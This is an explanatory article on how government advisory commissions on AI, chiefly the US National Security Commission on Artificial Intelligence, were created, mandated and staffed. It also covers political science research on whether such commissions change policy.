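# How government advisory commissions have shaped AI policy

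## What advisory commissions are and which ones have dealt with AI

An advisory commission is a panel that a government appoints to recommend policy, with at least one member from outside government and no power to enact its recommendations. Governments have long used such panels, on subjects from terrorist attacks to motor fuel taxes. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview, counts 174 commissions created by the US Congress between 1989 and 2025, though some of them only planned anniversaries. Since 2018, several governments have asked advisory commissions for recommendations on AI. The best known is the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

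An advisory commission may be called an "expert group" or a "working group", and many bodies with "commission" in their names are not advisory commissions. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission is a regulator with legal authority over the companies it oversees. The European Commission, which appointed one of the panels discussed below, is the executive of the European Union.

Two other kinds of group are easier to confuse with advisory commissions because they also study a problem and write a report. One is the legislators' task force, such as the group of 24 sitting members that the US House of Representatives formed on AI in 2024. Its members can introduce and vote on the bills they recommend. The other is the task force of government officials, such as the "Super Intelligence Force" on AI that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry,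 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members.

In December 2025, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a bill that would require a Pentagon "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" to study AI systems approaching human-level ability across all tasks, and what rival states were doing about them. An outside commission could have received the same assignment. But DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the co-chairs were to be the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that the members would include the armed services' second-ranking officers.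 People in those posts can put many of their own conclusions into effect, while a commission of outsiders has to persuade someone else to act.

### Six commissions on AI

The table lists the bodies that matter most for AI policy. In its second column, NDAA stands for the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly US defence policy law.

| Body | Creator | Years | Mandate | Main report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
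| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | US Congress, in the fiscal 2019 NDAA | 2018–2021 | Find ways to advance AI for US national security and defence | *Final Report* (2021) |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) | US Congress, in the fiscal 2001 NDAA | Since 2000 | Report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US security | Annual report to Congress; for AI, the 2024 edition |
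| US National AI Advisory Committee | US Congress, in the fiscal 2021 NDAA | Founding law 2021, first members 2022 | Advise the president on the national AI programme, including competitiveness, jobs, ethics and safety | *Year 1 Report* (2023) |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Commission | 2018–2020 | Draft ethics guidelines and recommend policy and investment | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) |
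| California's working group on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) | Governor Gavin Newsom | 2024–2025 | Advise the state on safeguards for such models | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Secretary-General António Guterres | 2023–2024 | Recommend ways to govern AI internationally | *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) |

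### Who creates a commission and who sits on it

A legislature can create an advisory commission by passing a law, and a president, governor or agency head can create one by order. Of the 1,021 committees that came under the US federal law on advisory committees in fiscal 2023, statutes required 58 per cent and presidential directives only 3 per cent, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Agencies set up the rest, on their own authority or with permission from Congress.

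The Congressional Research Service uses "congressional commission" only for a temporary, independent body that Congress establishes, that has an advisory or commemorative role, that reports to Congress, and whose members Congress at least partly appoints. A panel created by Congress may therefore not qualify. NSCAI meets the definition and is on the Service's list. The USCC is not on the list, presumably because it has no end date. The National AI Advisory Committee does not meet the definition because Congress left the choice of members to the executive branch.

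Appointment rules differ considerably even among these three. The executive branch chose some of NSCAI's 15 members, and individual leaders of congressional committees from both parties chose the rest. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported several of the choices. Jim Inhofe, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, picked Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, picked Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who became NSCAI's vice chair. Adam Schiff of the House intelligence committee picked Steve Chien, who supervised an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

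The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Charter* splits control of its twelve seats evenly between the parties, with three for each party's leader in each chamber of Congress. Members serve renewable terms of about two years. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section gives every appointment to the secretary of commerce, who must look for members from universities, companies, civil rights and disability groups, and federal laboratories, among others.

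### From mandate to final report

A commission's mandate is the part of its founding law or order that sets its task. Congress told NSCAI to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defence needs. The mandate also covered the risks of military AI, its implications for international law, and ethics, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2018. The National AI Advisory Committee's mandate listed thirteen topics, including US competitiveness, the effect of AI on workers, legal responsibility for what AI systems do, and progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work.

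Congress lets nearly all its advisory commissions hold hearings and usually lets them request material from federal agencies, but it only occasionally grants them subpoena power, which compels testimony or documents, according to *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022). NSCAI apparently had no such power. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found no suggestion of it in the statute or the record. The commission relied on cooperation instead, including more than 100 briefings from agencies and members of Congress.

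Commissions usually produce a final report, which sets out their findings and recommendations and normally ends their work. Deadlines have ranged from less than six months to three years or more. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) issued an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports that November and in October 2020 because, its members explained, AI was moving too fast for a single assessment. Its *Final Report* followed in 2021, with sixteen chapters of recommendations and separate "Blueprints for Action" for government departments. The commissioners attached draft laws, draft executive orders and a table of the funding they wanted. The USCC is permanent, so instead of a final report it must send Congress a new report by 1 December each year.

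Nobody has to act on an advisory commission's recommendations. Congress usually has no duty even to reply, and federal law on advisory committees leaves the decision on their recommendations to federal officials. The commissions on closing US military bases were a well-known exception. By law, if the president approved a commission's list of closures, it took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list within a set time. Members could therefore let bases close without voting to close the one in their own district. None of the six AI bodies had a power like that.

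No one has to follow an advisory commission's advice, but the Congressional Research Service lists several common reasons for appointing one. Legislators may lack the expertise, or the subject may fall under several committees, as AI does. A panel with members from both parties can also make a proposal more credible than a partisan bill would be, and prestigious members attract attention. Critics say commissions let politicians take credit for addressing a hard subject without taking a position on it. They add that each commission costs between several hundred thousand dollars and more than $10 million, and that decision-makers mostly ignore the results. The political scientist Jordan Tama has tested the claim that commissions are ignored against the record of US national security commissions.

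### The NDAA, authorization and appropriation

All three US federal bodies in the table began as provisions in an NDAA, and their proposals often go into one too. Congress has enacted an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a measure that would never get a vote of its own can pass as part of it. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each prepare a version, and members of both chambers then normally negotiate a single text. In 2018 the House approved the negotiated text by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019). President Trump signed it on 13 August, and Section 1051 created NSCAI.

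In Congress, an authorization permits a programme to exist and to receive money, while a separate act, called an appropriation, supplies the money. The *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), whose full title begins "An act to authorize appropriations", does not itself supply money. The USCC's charter has a typical authorization clause, which allows "such sums as may be necessary" for each year's work, but the commission depends on a later spending law for its actual budget. A recommendation can therefore be included in the NDAA and never be funded.

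### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after finding that advisory panels had multiplied and that the public could see little of what they did. The act covers panels that the president or an agency establishes or uses for advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. This exception is why a group of senior officials can usually meet in private.

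A panel under the Act must file a charter describing its task before it meets. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. It must announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and make its records available, with exceptions for classified and other protected material. Congress can exempt a particular body from some or all of these requirements. It originally exempted the USCC but ended the exemption in 2005. The National AI Advisory Committee is exempt only from the section that would otherwise end it after two years. The Act does not apply to the Californian, European or UN panels.

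A lawsuit settled whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for access to the commission's papers and meetings, which had been closed to the public. It sued two weeks later. Government lawyers argued that NSCAI was an agency and so could not also be an advisory committee. They also argued that it was exempt because its members, whom the founding law made federal employees, counted as permanent part-time staff. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected both arguments in June 2020. He held that the members' jobs were temporary. He also noted that the law creating NSCAI exempted another new commission, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which suggested that Congress had deliberately not exempted NSCAI.

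NSCAI held its first public meeting the following month, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). In their final report, the commissioners named transparency as one of their two guiding principles and counted five public sessions, about fifteen hours of debate, and more than 700 pages of drafts open to comment. But the public sessions began only after a court had required them, when the commission had already published two reports.

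### How to describe the advice and what becomes of it

Framing is the choice of how to define a problem. It makes some solutions seem natural and others irrelevant. For example, a panel will think first of testing if it sees AI as a product that may fail, but of speed if it sees AI as a contest. Race framing presents AI mainly as a contest between countries that one's own side must win. NSCAI's commissioners used this framing when they presented their recommendations as "a strategy for winning the AI era".

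A safety recommendation is meant to prevent harm from AI systems, for example through testing, disclosure, human control or restraint between states. The same commissioners also made some safety recommendations. They urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

Three more terms, adoption, influence and implementation, describe what happens after a report comes out. Suppose a commission recommends that hospitals report every serious error by a diagnostic AI system to a national register, and a year later parliament passes a law creating one. The recommendation has been adopted, because it now appears in official policy, whatever the cause. The commission had influence only if policy would have been different without it. It had none if the health ministry had already drafted the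 same bill and was going to pass it anyway, but it had some if the ministry had wanted a voluntary scheme and the report changed the minister's mind. Implementation begins when the register has money and staff and the hospitals' reports start to arrive.

Statutes and budgets show whether a government adopted a commission's recommendations and, to a large extent, how it carried them out. They are rarely enough to establish the commission's influence, which depends on what officials were planning before it reported and what they would have done without it.

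## What research finds about when commissions change policy

Advisory commissions have a poor reputation in Washington. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke about a retiring president who advised his successor to blame his predecessor in the first crisis, appoint a commission in the second, and prepare the same advice for the next president in the third.

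Jordan Tama shows in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that many scholars have thought commissions have little influence. The law professor Mark Fenster described their influence as ranging "from marginal to nil". Kenneth Kitts examined five panels in *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2006) and concluded that presidents use them to deflect criticism and keep control of policy. This tactic can misfire, as it did for President Lyndon Johnson when he appointed the Kerner Commission after the Detroit riots of 1967. The commission blamed white institutions for creating and maintaining the ghetto, and its report sold more than two million copies and embarrassed Johnson. But according to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), the report produced no significant change in policy.

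Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, reviewed twelve major commissions and task forces that examined US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 2001 attacks. Most of them saw the same need for reorganization, but the government did little about it, as Erik Dahl recounts in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book.

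The first systematic study of what governments do with commission reports had been more favourable. In 1975 Thomas Wolanin traced the official response to 99 commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them.

Wolanin and Zegart partly measured different things. Wolanin counted adoption, so a commission with thirty recommendations passes that test if the government acts on a single important one, even one that officials had already planned. Zegart asked whether agencies had implemented the proposals.

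### Tama's theory of influence

Tama starts from the fact that Congress and the president often fail to adopt reforms that many of them want. The parties disagree, agencies protect their own powers, and most significant bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Even when nearly everyone accepts that something must change, politicians may favour different changes, which leaves the existing arrangement in place.

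A commission can break this kind of deadlock by supplying a focal point, a proposal that politicians can agree on when they want change but disagree about its form. Suppose half the reformers in Congress want to merge two agencies and the other half want to put a coordinator above both. Each group prefers the other's plan to nothing, but neither wants to give in first. If a respected panel recommends a coordinator, the group that wanted a merger can accept that plan without giving in to the other side.

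Tama argues that a commission's proposals stand out among many because commissions have political credibility. He traces that credibility to their members, who are independent of the president and Congress, have high standing, and come from both parties. When such a group agrees unanimously, legislators can infer that its plan is sound and that they can safely support it.

More than two-thirds of the panels that Tama studied issued unanimous final reports. Many members are retired politicians or officials who, in the words of former secretary of state James Baker, "have no political ax to grind". They also spend dozens of hours together in private, and they know that a divided report will have less influence. Sitting legislators, however, can win publicity by dissenting. Twelve of the eighteen members of the 2010 commission on the federal debt were sitting members of Congress. Only eleven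 of the eighteen approved its final proposals, and Congress had not adopted them when Tama wrote the following year.

If Tama is right that a commission's power doesn't usually come from technical knowledge, then appointing senior figures whom both parties trust does more for an AI panel's influence than filling it with computer scientists.

Many credible panels still change nothing. In ordinary times, interest groups and officials who benefit from the existing arrangement can usually block reform. A crisis makes that arrangement unpopular and politically damaging to defend. Political pressure is hard to measure, so Tama counts any disaster or government scandal as a crisis. In his terms, a crisis commission is formed in response to a crisis, and an agenda commission is formed without one to advance a policy goal. Tama notes the irony that, under the theory, commissions politicians create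 to deflect pressure tend to bring about more reform than those they create to change policy.

One of his examples is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President George W. Bush created it in February 2004, days after the head of the search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction told Congress that he had found no evidence of any. Bush mainly wanted to defuse the issue before an election. The commission's unanimous report, released in March 2005, made 74 proposals. One was to combine three divisions of the FBI into a national security service, which the FBI's director opposed. Another was to place several parts of the Justice Department under a new assistant attorney general, which officials there disagreed about. Bush endorsed both, his homeland security adviser pressed the agencies to comply, and within a year both changes were under way.

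A senior administration official told Tama that the White House had not considered overhauls on that scale before the commission reported. Officials at the FBI and the Justice Department agreed that the changes would not have happened without it. Their accounts are good evidence that the commission influenced policy, and not only that its recommendations were adopted. Tama's later article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* concludes more generally that reforms inspired by commissions often centralize policy making, so a president can use a commission to assert power over agencies.

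According to Tama, commissions are also more likely to change policy when the executive branch creates them and when their mandate is narrow. Congress takes longer to set up a panel and choose its members, so the opportunity for reform may have passed by the time the report is ready, and congressional panels also tend to be more polarized. Congress still created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011, despite its panels' poorer record. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and then to campaign for their proposals.

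A commission's influence also depends on what its members do after they report. Harold Brown, who led a 1990s commission on intelligence, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes "a full-court press with lots of media exposure", and admitted that his own panel had made no big push. Tama adds that a proposal needs a champion inside government, though the champion may appear only after the report. He also found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so a panel with a long list does best to promote a few of them.

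### The evidence from 51 panels

Tama tested the theory on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary panels created by an act of Congress or an executive directive that had purely advisory power, included at least one private citizen, and had to deliver a final report within four years.

To measure each panel's impact, he checked whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, staff and government officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. A 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61.

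In his chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), Tama looked for the sources of impact using regressions, which estimate how strongly one factor, such as crisis origin, is associated with higher impact after accounting for the other factors in the model. The results supported all three of his conditions. In his closing chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (2011), Tama concluded that the sceptics were right about agenda commissions but wrong about crisis commissions.

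The differences are moderate. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites averages from Tama's work. For crisis commissions created by the executive branch, about half of the recommendations were implemented. For commissions without a crisis, around 31 per cent were fully adopted. The two figures may not use quite the same standard, and simple averages do not account for other differences between the panels. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with Fenster's "marginal to nil", at least as a description of adoption. An agenda commission can get nearly a third of its proposals into policy and still fit the theory.

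Eight case studies of panels on terrorism supplement the statistics, and they are better evidence of influence because Tama could ask officials what would have happened without the panels. They also show that a commission can have an effect without proposing anything new. The Long Commission criticized the US intervention in Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger already opposed the intervention, and former officials said that the report strengthened his position and hastened President Reagan's decision to withdraw. In his reply to Holsti and colleagues, Tama acknowledges that most commission recommendations were first proposed by someone else.

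### Doubts about the findings

The regression covers only 51 panels and has several explanatory factors, so a few unusual panels can change the results. The 9/11 Commission, which had the highest rating, met only one of the three conditions because Congress created it and its mandate was broad.

A more serious problem is that governments appoint crisis commissions when they are under pressure to change something, so the crisis might have brought reform without any commission. The statistics can't test this because they only compare commissions with one another. The argument that the commissions themselves made a difference therefore rests on the case studies and on the memories of the people Tama interviewed.

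Some of those people were rating their own work. Tama also had six or fewer ratings for half the panels, and only two for some. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in the Holsti and colleagues roundtable, found two of the scores implausible. A commission on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with quiet improvements in how the agencies worked. Johnson had been an assistant to Les Aspin, the commission's chairman, so he was hardly neutral, but his complaint about the small samples is fair. Tama replied that the officials who rated panels would have taken behind-the-scenes effects into account.

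Dahl wrote that Tama's definition of success "sets the bar rather low". Tama counts a commission as successful if it prompts a new law or policy, whether or not the policy lasts or does any good. The panel that investigated the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa counts as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, although it did not change how Americans saw the threat from terrorism. Dahl did not consider the low bar a weakness, since most commissions have disbanded by the time anyone implements their proposals. The low bar helps explain why Tama and Zegart disagree. Tama also attributes the disagreement to Zegart's focus on the 1990s, when most intelligence panels did not follow a major crisis.

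The two-year limit raises the opposite problem, because some commissions have their effect later or by an unexpected route. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats, recommended a gradual withdrawal of US troops, but President Bush rejected its main proposals. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer, thought Tama overreached in crediting the group with influence anyway. Tama answered that senior officials in Barack Obama's 2008 campaign had told him they deliberately based Obama's Iraq plan on the report. Still, in a separate article on the group, *The Power and Limitations of Commissions*, Tama concluded that commissions usually cannot bridge party divisions on prominent, highly polarized issues.

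Christopher Kirchhoff's dissertation, *Fixing the national security state*, gives a different explanation of a commission's power. It studies the Iraq Study Group and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, with the 9/11 Commission as background. Kirchhoff argues that a commission earns credibility by finding and publicizing the government's errors rather than by having famous members, and that this work takes an aggressive professional staff. If so, a panel that investigates a failure has an advantage over one that only gives advice. None of the AI bodies had a disaster to investigate, so their prospects would be poor on Kirchhoff's account too.

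The Foundation for American Innovation's *Presidential Reform Commissions* examines commissions since 1900 on reforming the executive branch and finds that every successful one had a plan for implementing its recommendations. This finding doesn't show how many unsuccessful commissions also had a plan.

The pattern may not hold outside US national security. Tama notes that changes to taxes or pensions meet more resistance because they affect most Americans directly, which changes to foreign policy or security agencies rarely do. He expects commissions on domestic issues and in other countries to have substantial effects after crises too, but presents this as a subject for further research. Within AI policy, the military's use of AI resembles his cases, but rules for AI companies differ because they affect private firms that can lobby against them.

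### When a government wants something other than advice

Governments may appoint commissions for reasons other than adopting their proposals. Tama's chapter *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011) lists many such purposes that scholars have identified, including political cover, relief from public pressure and preventing someone else's unwanted initiative. A panel can also delay a decision. In Britain, the wish to avoid short-term blame, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly affect whether ministers appoint an inquiry after a crisis. A minister who wants delay or cover gets it when the panel is announced, and loses little if the report is ignored.

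Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) examines how immigration authorities in Britain, Germany and the European Commission used research. They used it to solve problems, to show that they were competent and that their decisions deserved respect, which Boswell calls legitimation, and to support positions they already held. An expert group can serve either of the last two purposes without changing any policy. Those purposes also make adoption harder to interpret, because a government that appoints experts to support a settled plan will naturally adopt their advice.

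Sweden and Norway routinely use commissions to prepare laws. The government often appoints one before a major reform, with academics, civil servants and sometimes interest groups or political parties among its members. It then sends the commission's report out for comment before drafting a bill. Johan Christensen and Cathrine Holst (2017) found that academics have taken a growing share of the seats on Norwegian commissions since the 1970s. Because the government usually intends to legislate already, a Nordic commission can get its attention without a disaster. Tama's crisis condition may therefore reflect deadlock in Washington more than a general feature of commissions.

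### How two bodies scored themselves

Most claims about how many recommendations a government has adopted come from the commission itself or its former staff. One of the best-documented cases is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law as NSCAI to devise a strategy against major cyberattacks. Its main report, published in March 2020, made 82 recommendations. CSC 2.0, a successor project at FDD, grades progress on them every year, and the commission's former executive director, Mark Montgomery, co-writes the assessments.

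In September 2022, the *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2022) rated 25 of the 82 recommendations as implemented and another 23 as nearing implementation or partly implemented. The table shows the share of the 82 recommendations at each grade in the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025).

| Year | Implemented | Nearing or partial | On track | Limited progress | Significant barriers |
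|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

In 2022, "implemented" covered any recommendation that Congress had written into law and any goal that the executive branch had started working on or would soon start working on. This is closer to adoption than to implementation, since a new programme could earn the top grade before it had staff. Ma and Montgomery acknowledged that they also counted actions that matched a recommendation, whatever had prompted them. The commission had developed its ideas in hundreds of conversations, many of them with people in government, so official actions had shaped the recommendations as well as being shaped by them.

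No specific crisis prompted the Solarium commission, Congress created it and its mandate was broad, so it met none of Tama's three conditions. In its memo, FDD presents the commission as an exception to his findings, comparing the 58 per cent of its recommendations that were wholly or partly implemented about two years after the report with Tama's 31 per cent for commissions without a crisis. But Tama's figure counts only fully adopted recommendations. The matching Solarium figure for 2022 is 30.5 per cent, which would make it almost exactly average for a commission without a crisis. Even this comparison is rough, because Tama looked at each panel's main recommendations, while the Solarium trackers cover all 82.

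The commission may still have done better than its origins would suggest. A critic at the Center for Strategic and International Studies had pointed out, in *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, that its report lacked the political impetus that the 9/11 attacks gave an earlier commission. Yet the NDAA that followed contained 27 provisions that carried out 25 of its recommendations, by Ma and Montgomery's count. Four of the commission's fourteen members were sitting legislators, some of them on the committees that write the NDAA, and four came from the executive branch. Staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into draft legislation. Montgomery also credits luck, because the pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020 and lawmakers looking for provisions found the commission's ready to use.

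The 2025 grades show that adoption can be temporary. The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29 in a year. One original proposal was to strengthen a federal centre for intelligence on cyber threats. The Biden administration re-established the centre, but the director of national intelligence announced its closure in August 2025. FDD's October 2025 memo still stated that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented". The annual assessment published that month put the share at 35 per cent, or about 70 per cent including those partly implemented.

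The House Future of Defense Task Force used a similar scale and was even more generous. In September 2020, members of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties had made 55 detailed recommendations. In March 2022, the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) judged that 14 had been fully or nearly fully implemented. It put 34 in the categories for partial or early progress and 7 in the lowest category. The success rate is 25 per cent if only the first group counts, and 87 per cent if partial and early progress count too.

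Some of its grades, including one on AI, required little progress. The task force had called for the United States to win the "artificial intelligence race" on the model of the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first atomic bomb. Of the three steps under that heading, it graded one as partly implemented, one as starting and one as not implemented. The task force's call for the United States to lead the creation of a global treaty on AI was also graded as starting, based on the Pentagon's ethics guidelines, a non-binding UNESCO agreement and European rules that were then only a proposal. None of these was a treaty, and the United States did not lead the European or UNESCO work. A recommendation to "bolster and expand" a group on supply-chain security received the top grade because the government had extended the group's life by six months.

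The task force consisted entirely of legislators, who could vote for their own proposals, so Tama's findings do not apply to it. Even with that advantage, and while grading their own work, they gave full or nearly full marks to only a quarter of their recommendations. An outside commission that reports a much higher figure probably used a different standard.

### What the theory predicts for the AI commissions

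None of the six AI bodies arose from a disaster or scandal, so all lack the condition Tama considers most important. They differ on the other two conditions. The National AI Advisory Committee is a hybrid, because Congress created it but the secretary of commerce chooses its members. The breadth of a mandate is a matter of judgment. The mandate of California's working group seems narrow, because it dealt with safeguards for one class of AI model. NSCAI also had a single technology to study, but its mandate seems broad because it included subjects from military competition to ethics and international law.

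Only NSCAI clearly fits Tama's definition of a commission. The USCC and the National AI Advisory Committee have no fixed end date. The Californian, European and UN bodies resemble his commissions in form, but they advised governments or organizations outside the federal system he studied. The comparison is weakest for the UN body, because the secretary-general who appointed it cannot give orders to member states.

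| Body | Crisis origin | Executive creation | Narrow mandate | Within Tama's definition | Predicted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | No | No | No | Yes | Low |
| USCC | No | No | No | No, permanent | Low |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | No | Partly | No | No, no fixed end date | Low |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | No | Yes | No | By analogy only | Low to moderate |
| California's working group on frontier models | No | Yes | Yes | By analogy only | Moderate, the highest of the six |
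| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | No | Yes | No | By weak analogy | Low to moderate |

"Low" still allows for some adoption. If NSCAI were a typical agenda commission, somewhat under a third of its main recommendations would have become policy in full within about two years, including some that would have been adopted without it. NSCAI would contradict the theory only if it did much better than that on proposals the government was not already going to adopt.

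## How mandates and membership decide what a commission sees as the problem

Tama's research explains when politicians act on a commission's advice. Politicians also largely determine what that advice is about before the commission hears any evidence, when they choose the question in its mandate and appoint its members. A panel on city traffic will probably recommend wider roads if its mandate is to cut journey times and half its members build roads, but lower speed limits if its mandate is to cut deaths and half its members are surgeons.

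### What Congress asked NSCAI

Elise Stefanik, then the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on emerging military threats and capabilities, was the key lawmaker behind the provision that created NSCAI, according to the American Institute of Physics. The provision instructed the commission to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for security and defence, and listed nine subjects for it to review.

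NSCAI's slides, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reproduce the list of nine subjects. Five are mainly about competing or building capacity: US competitiveness, how to "maintain a technological advantage", international trends and foreign investment, research funding, and the recruitment of skilled workers. Two are about risk and ethics. One covers the dangers of military AI, including its implications for the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", or how a clash can grow into a larger conflict. The other covers ethical questions about future uses of AI in national security. The remaining two are data standards and the management of AI as it evolves.

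Congress placed all nine subjects under the instruction to advance AI, so the commissioners were to study risk as part of a plan for developing the technology. This left little room to ask whether the country should avoid building some systems. They could still raise that question under a tenth item, which covered any other matter the commission considered "relevant to the common defense".

The commissioners divided up the work in line with the mandate's emphasis. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), they formed four working groups and added special projects on three "cross-cutting issues", one of which was the responsible and ethical use of AI. NSCAI's second interim report, *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), had 66 recommendations in five parts. Four dealt with research, military and intelligence uses, talent, and the protection of US technological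 advantages. The fifth combined ethics with international cooperation. In their opening letter, Schmidt and his vice chair, Bob Work, wrote that whoever could "win the AI competition" would be in a position to "win a much larger game".

### Who the fifteen commissioners were

The table groups the commissioners by main background, using the posts that EPIC and Inside Defense list for them.

| Background | Number | Commissioners |
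|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 5 | Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
| Academia and research institutes | 4 | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International) |
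| Intelligence | 3 | Chris Darby (head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA), Gilman Louie (In-Q-Tel's founder, by then a private investor), Jason Matheny (former head of the intelligence agencies' advanced research body) |
| Defence | 2 | Bob Work (former deputy secretary of defense), Katharina McFarland (former assistant secretary of defense) |
| Civil society | 1 | Mignon Clyburn (Open Society Foundation fellow and former telecommunications regulator) |

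Several commissioners could go in more than one row. Louie sat on technical advisory boards at both Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Moore was still dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University when the Pentagon told Congress of his appointment in November 2018, and he moved to Google around the turn of the year. Only Clyburn fits under civil society at all, and most of her relevant experience was in government. None of the fifteen held a post at a labour union or at a group that campaigns on civil liberties or arms control.

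Some of the commission's members had worked on the dangers of AI. Matheny had studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Horvitz had founded a long-running study of AI's effects on society and co-founded the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that works on the responsible use of AI.

Twelve members of Congress each chose one NSCAI commissioner, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department chose one, so no single person was responsible for the overall balance. House Republicans picked Schmidt, Catz and Jassy, and a House Democrat, Adam Smith, picked Horvitz. Senator Mark Warner first chose Senator Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, so Warner appointed Darby instead. NSCAI therefore had no sitting legislators, unlike the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which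 had four.

The commissioners also had other jobs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in 2020 that the full commission met every other month and its working groups met monthly. The commission's charter allowed 26 staff, who presumably did much of the drafting.

### The charge that commissioners had conflicts of interest

Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing, and the Pentagon is a very large customer. One contract, JEDI, was worth $10 billion. In October 2021, just after the commission closed, WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* reported that Schmidt had stayed on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and had since invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. The commission's proposals included a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would draw on a pool of approved cloud companies.

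Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told WIRED that NSCAI was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose work could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Whittaker had earlier worked at Google, where she helped organize protests against a Pentagon drone project.

The commission's defenders replied that it needed people who understood the technology. A spokesperson for Schmidt said he had been chosen for his expertise and had filed the required ethics forms, which Pentagon lawyers reviewed. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, pointed out that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them. He added that it had consulted hundreds of companies and academics, as well as foreign allies. Horvitz said that all the commissioners,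 whatever their affiliation, were committed to national security. The companies mostly avoided the question, and Oracle did not respond.

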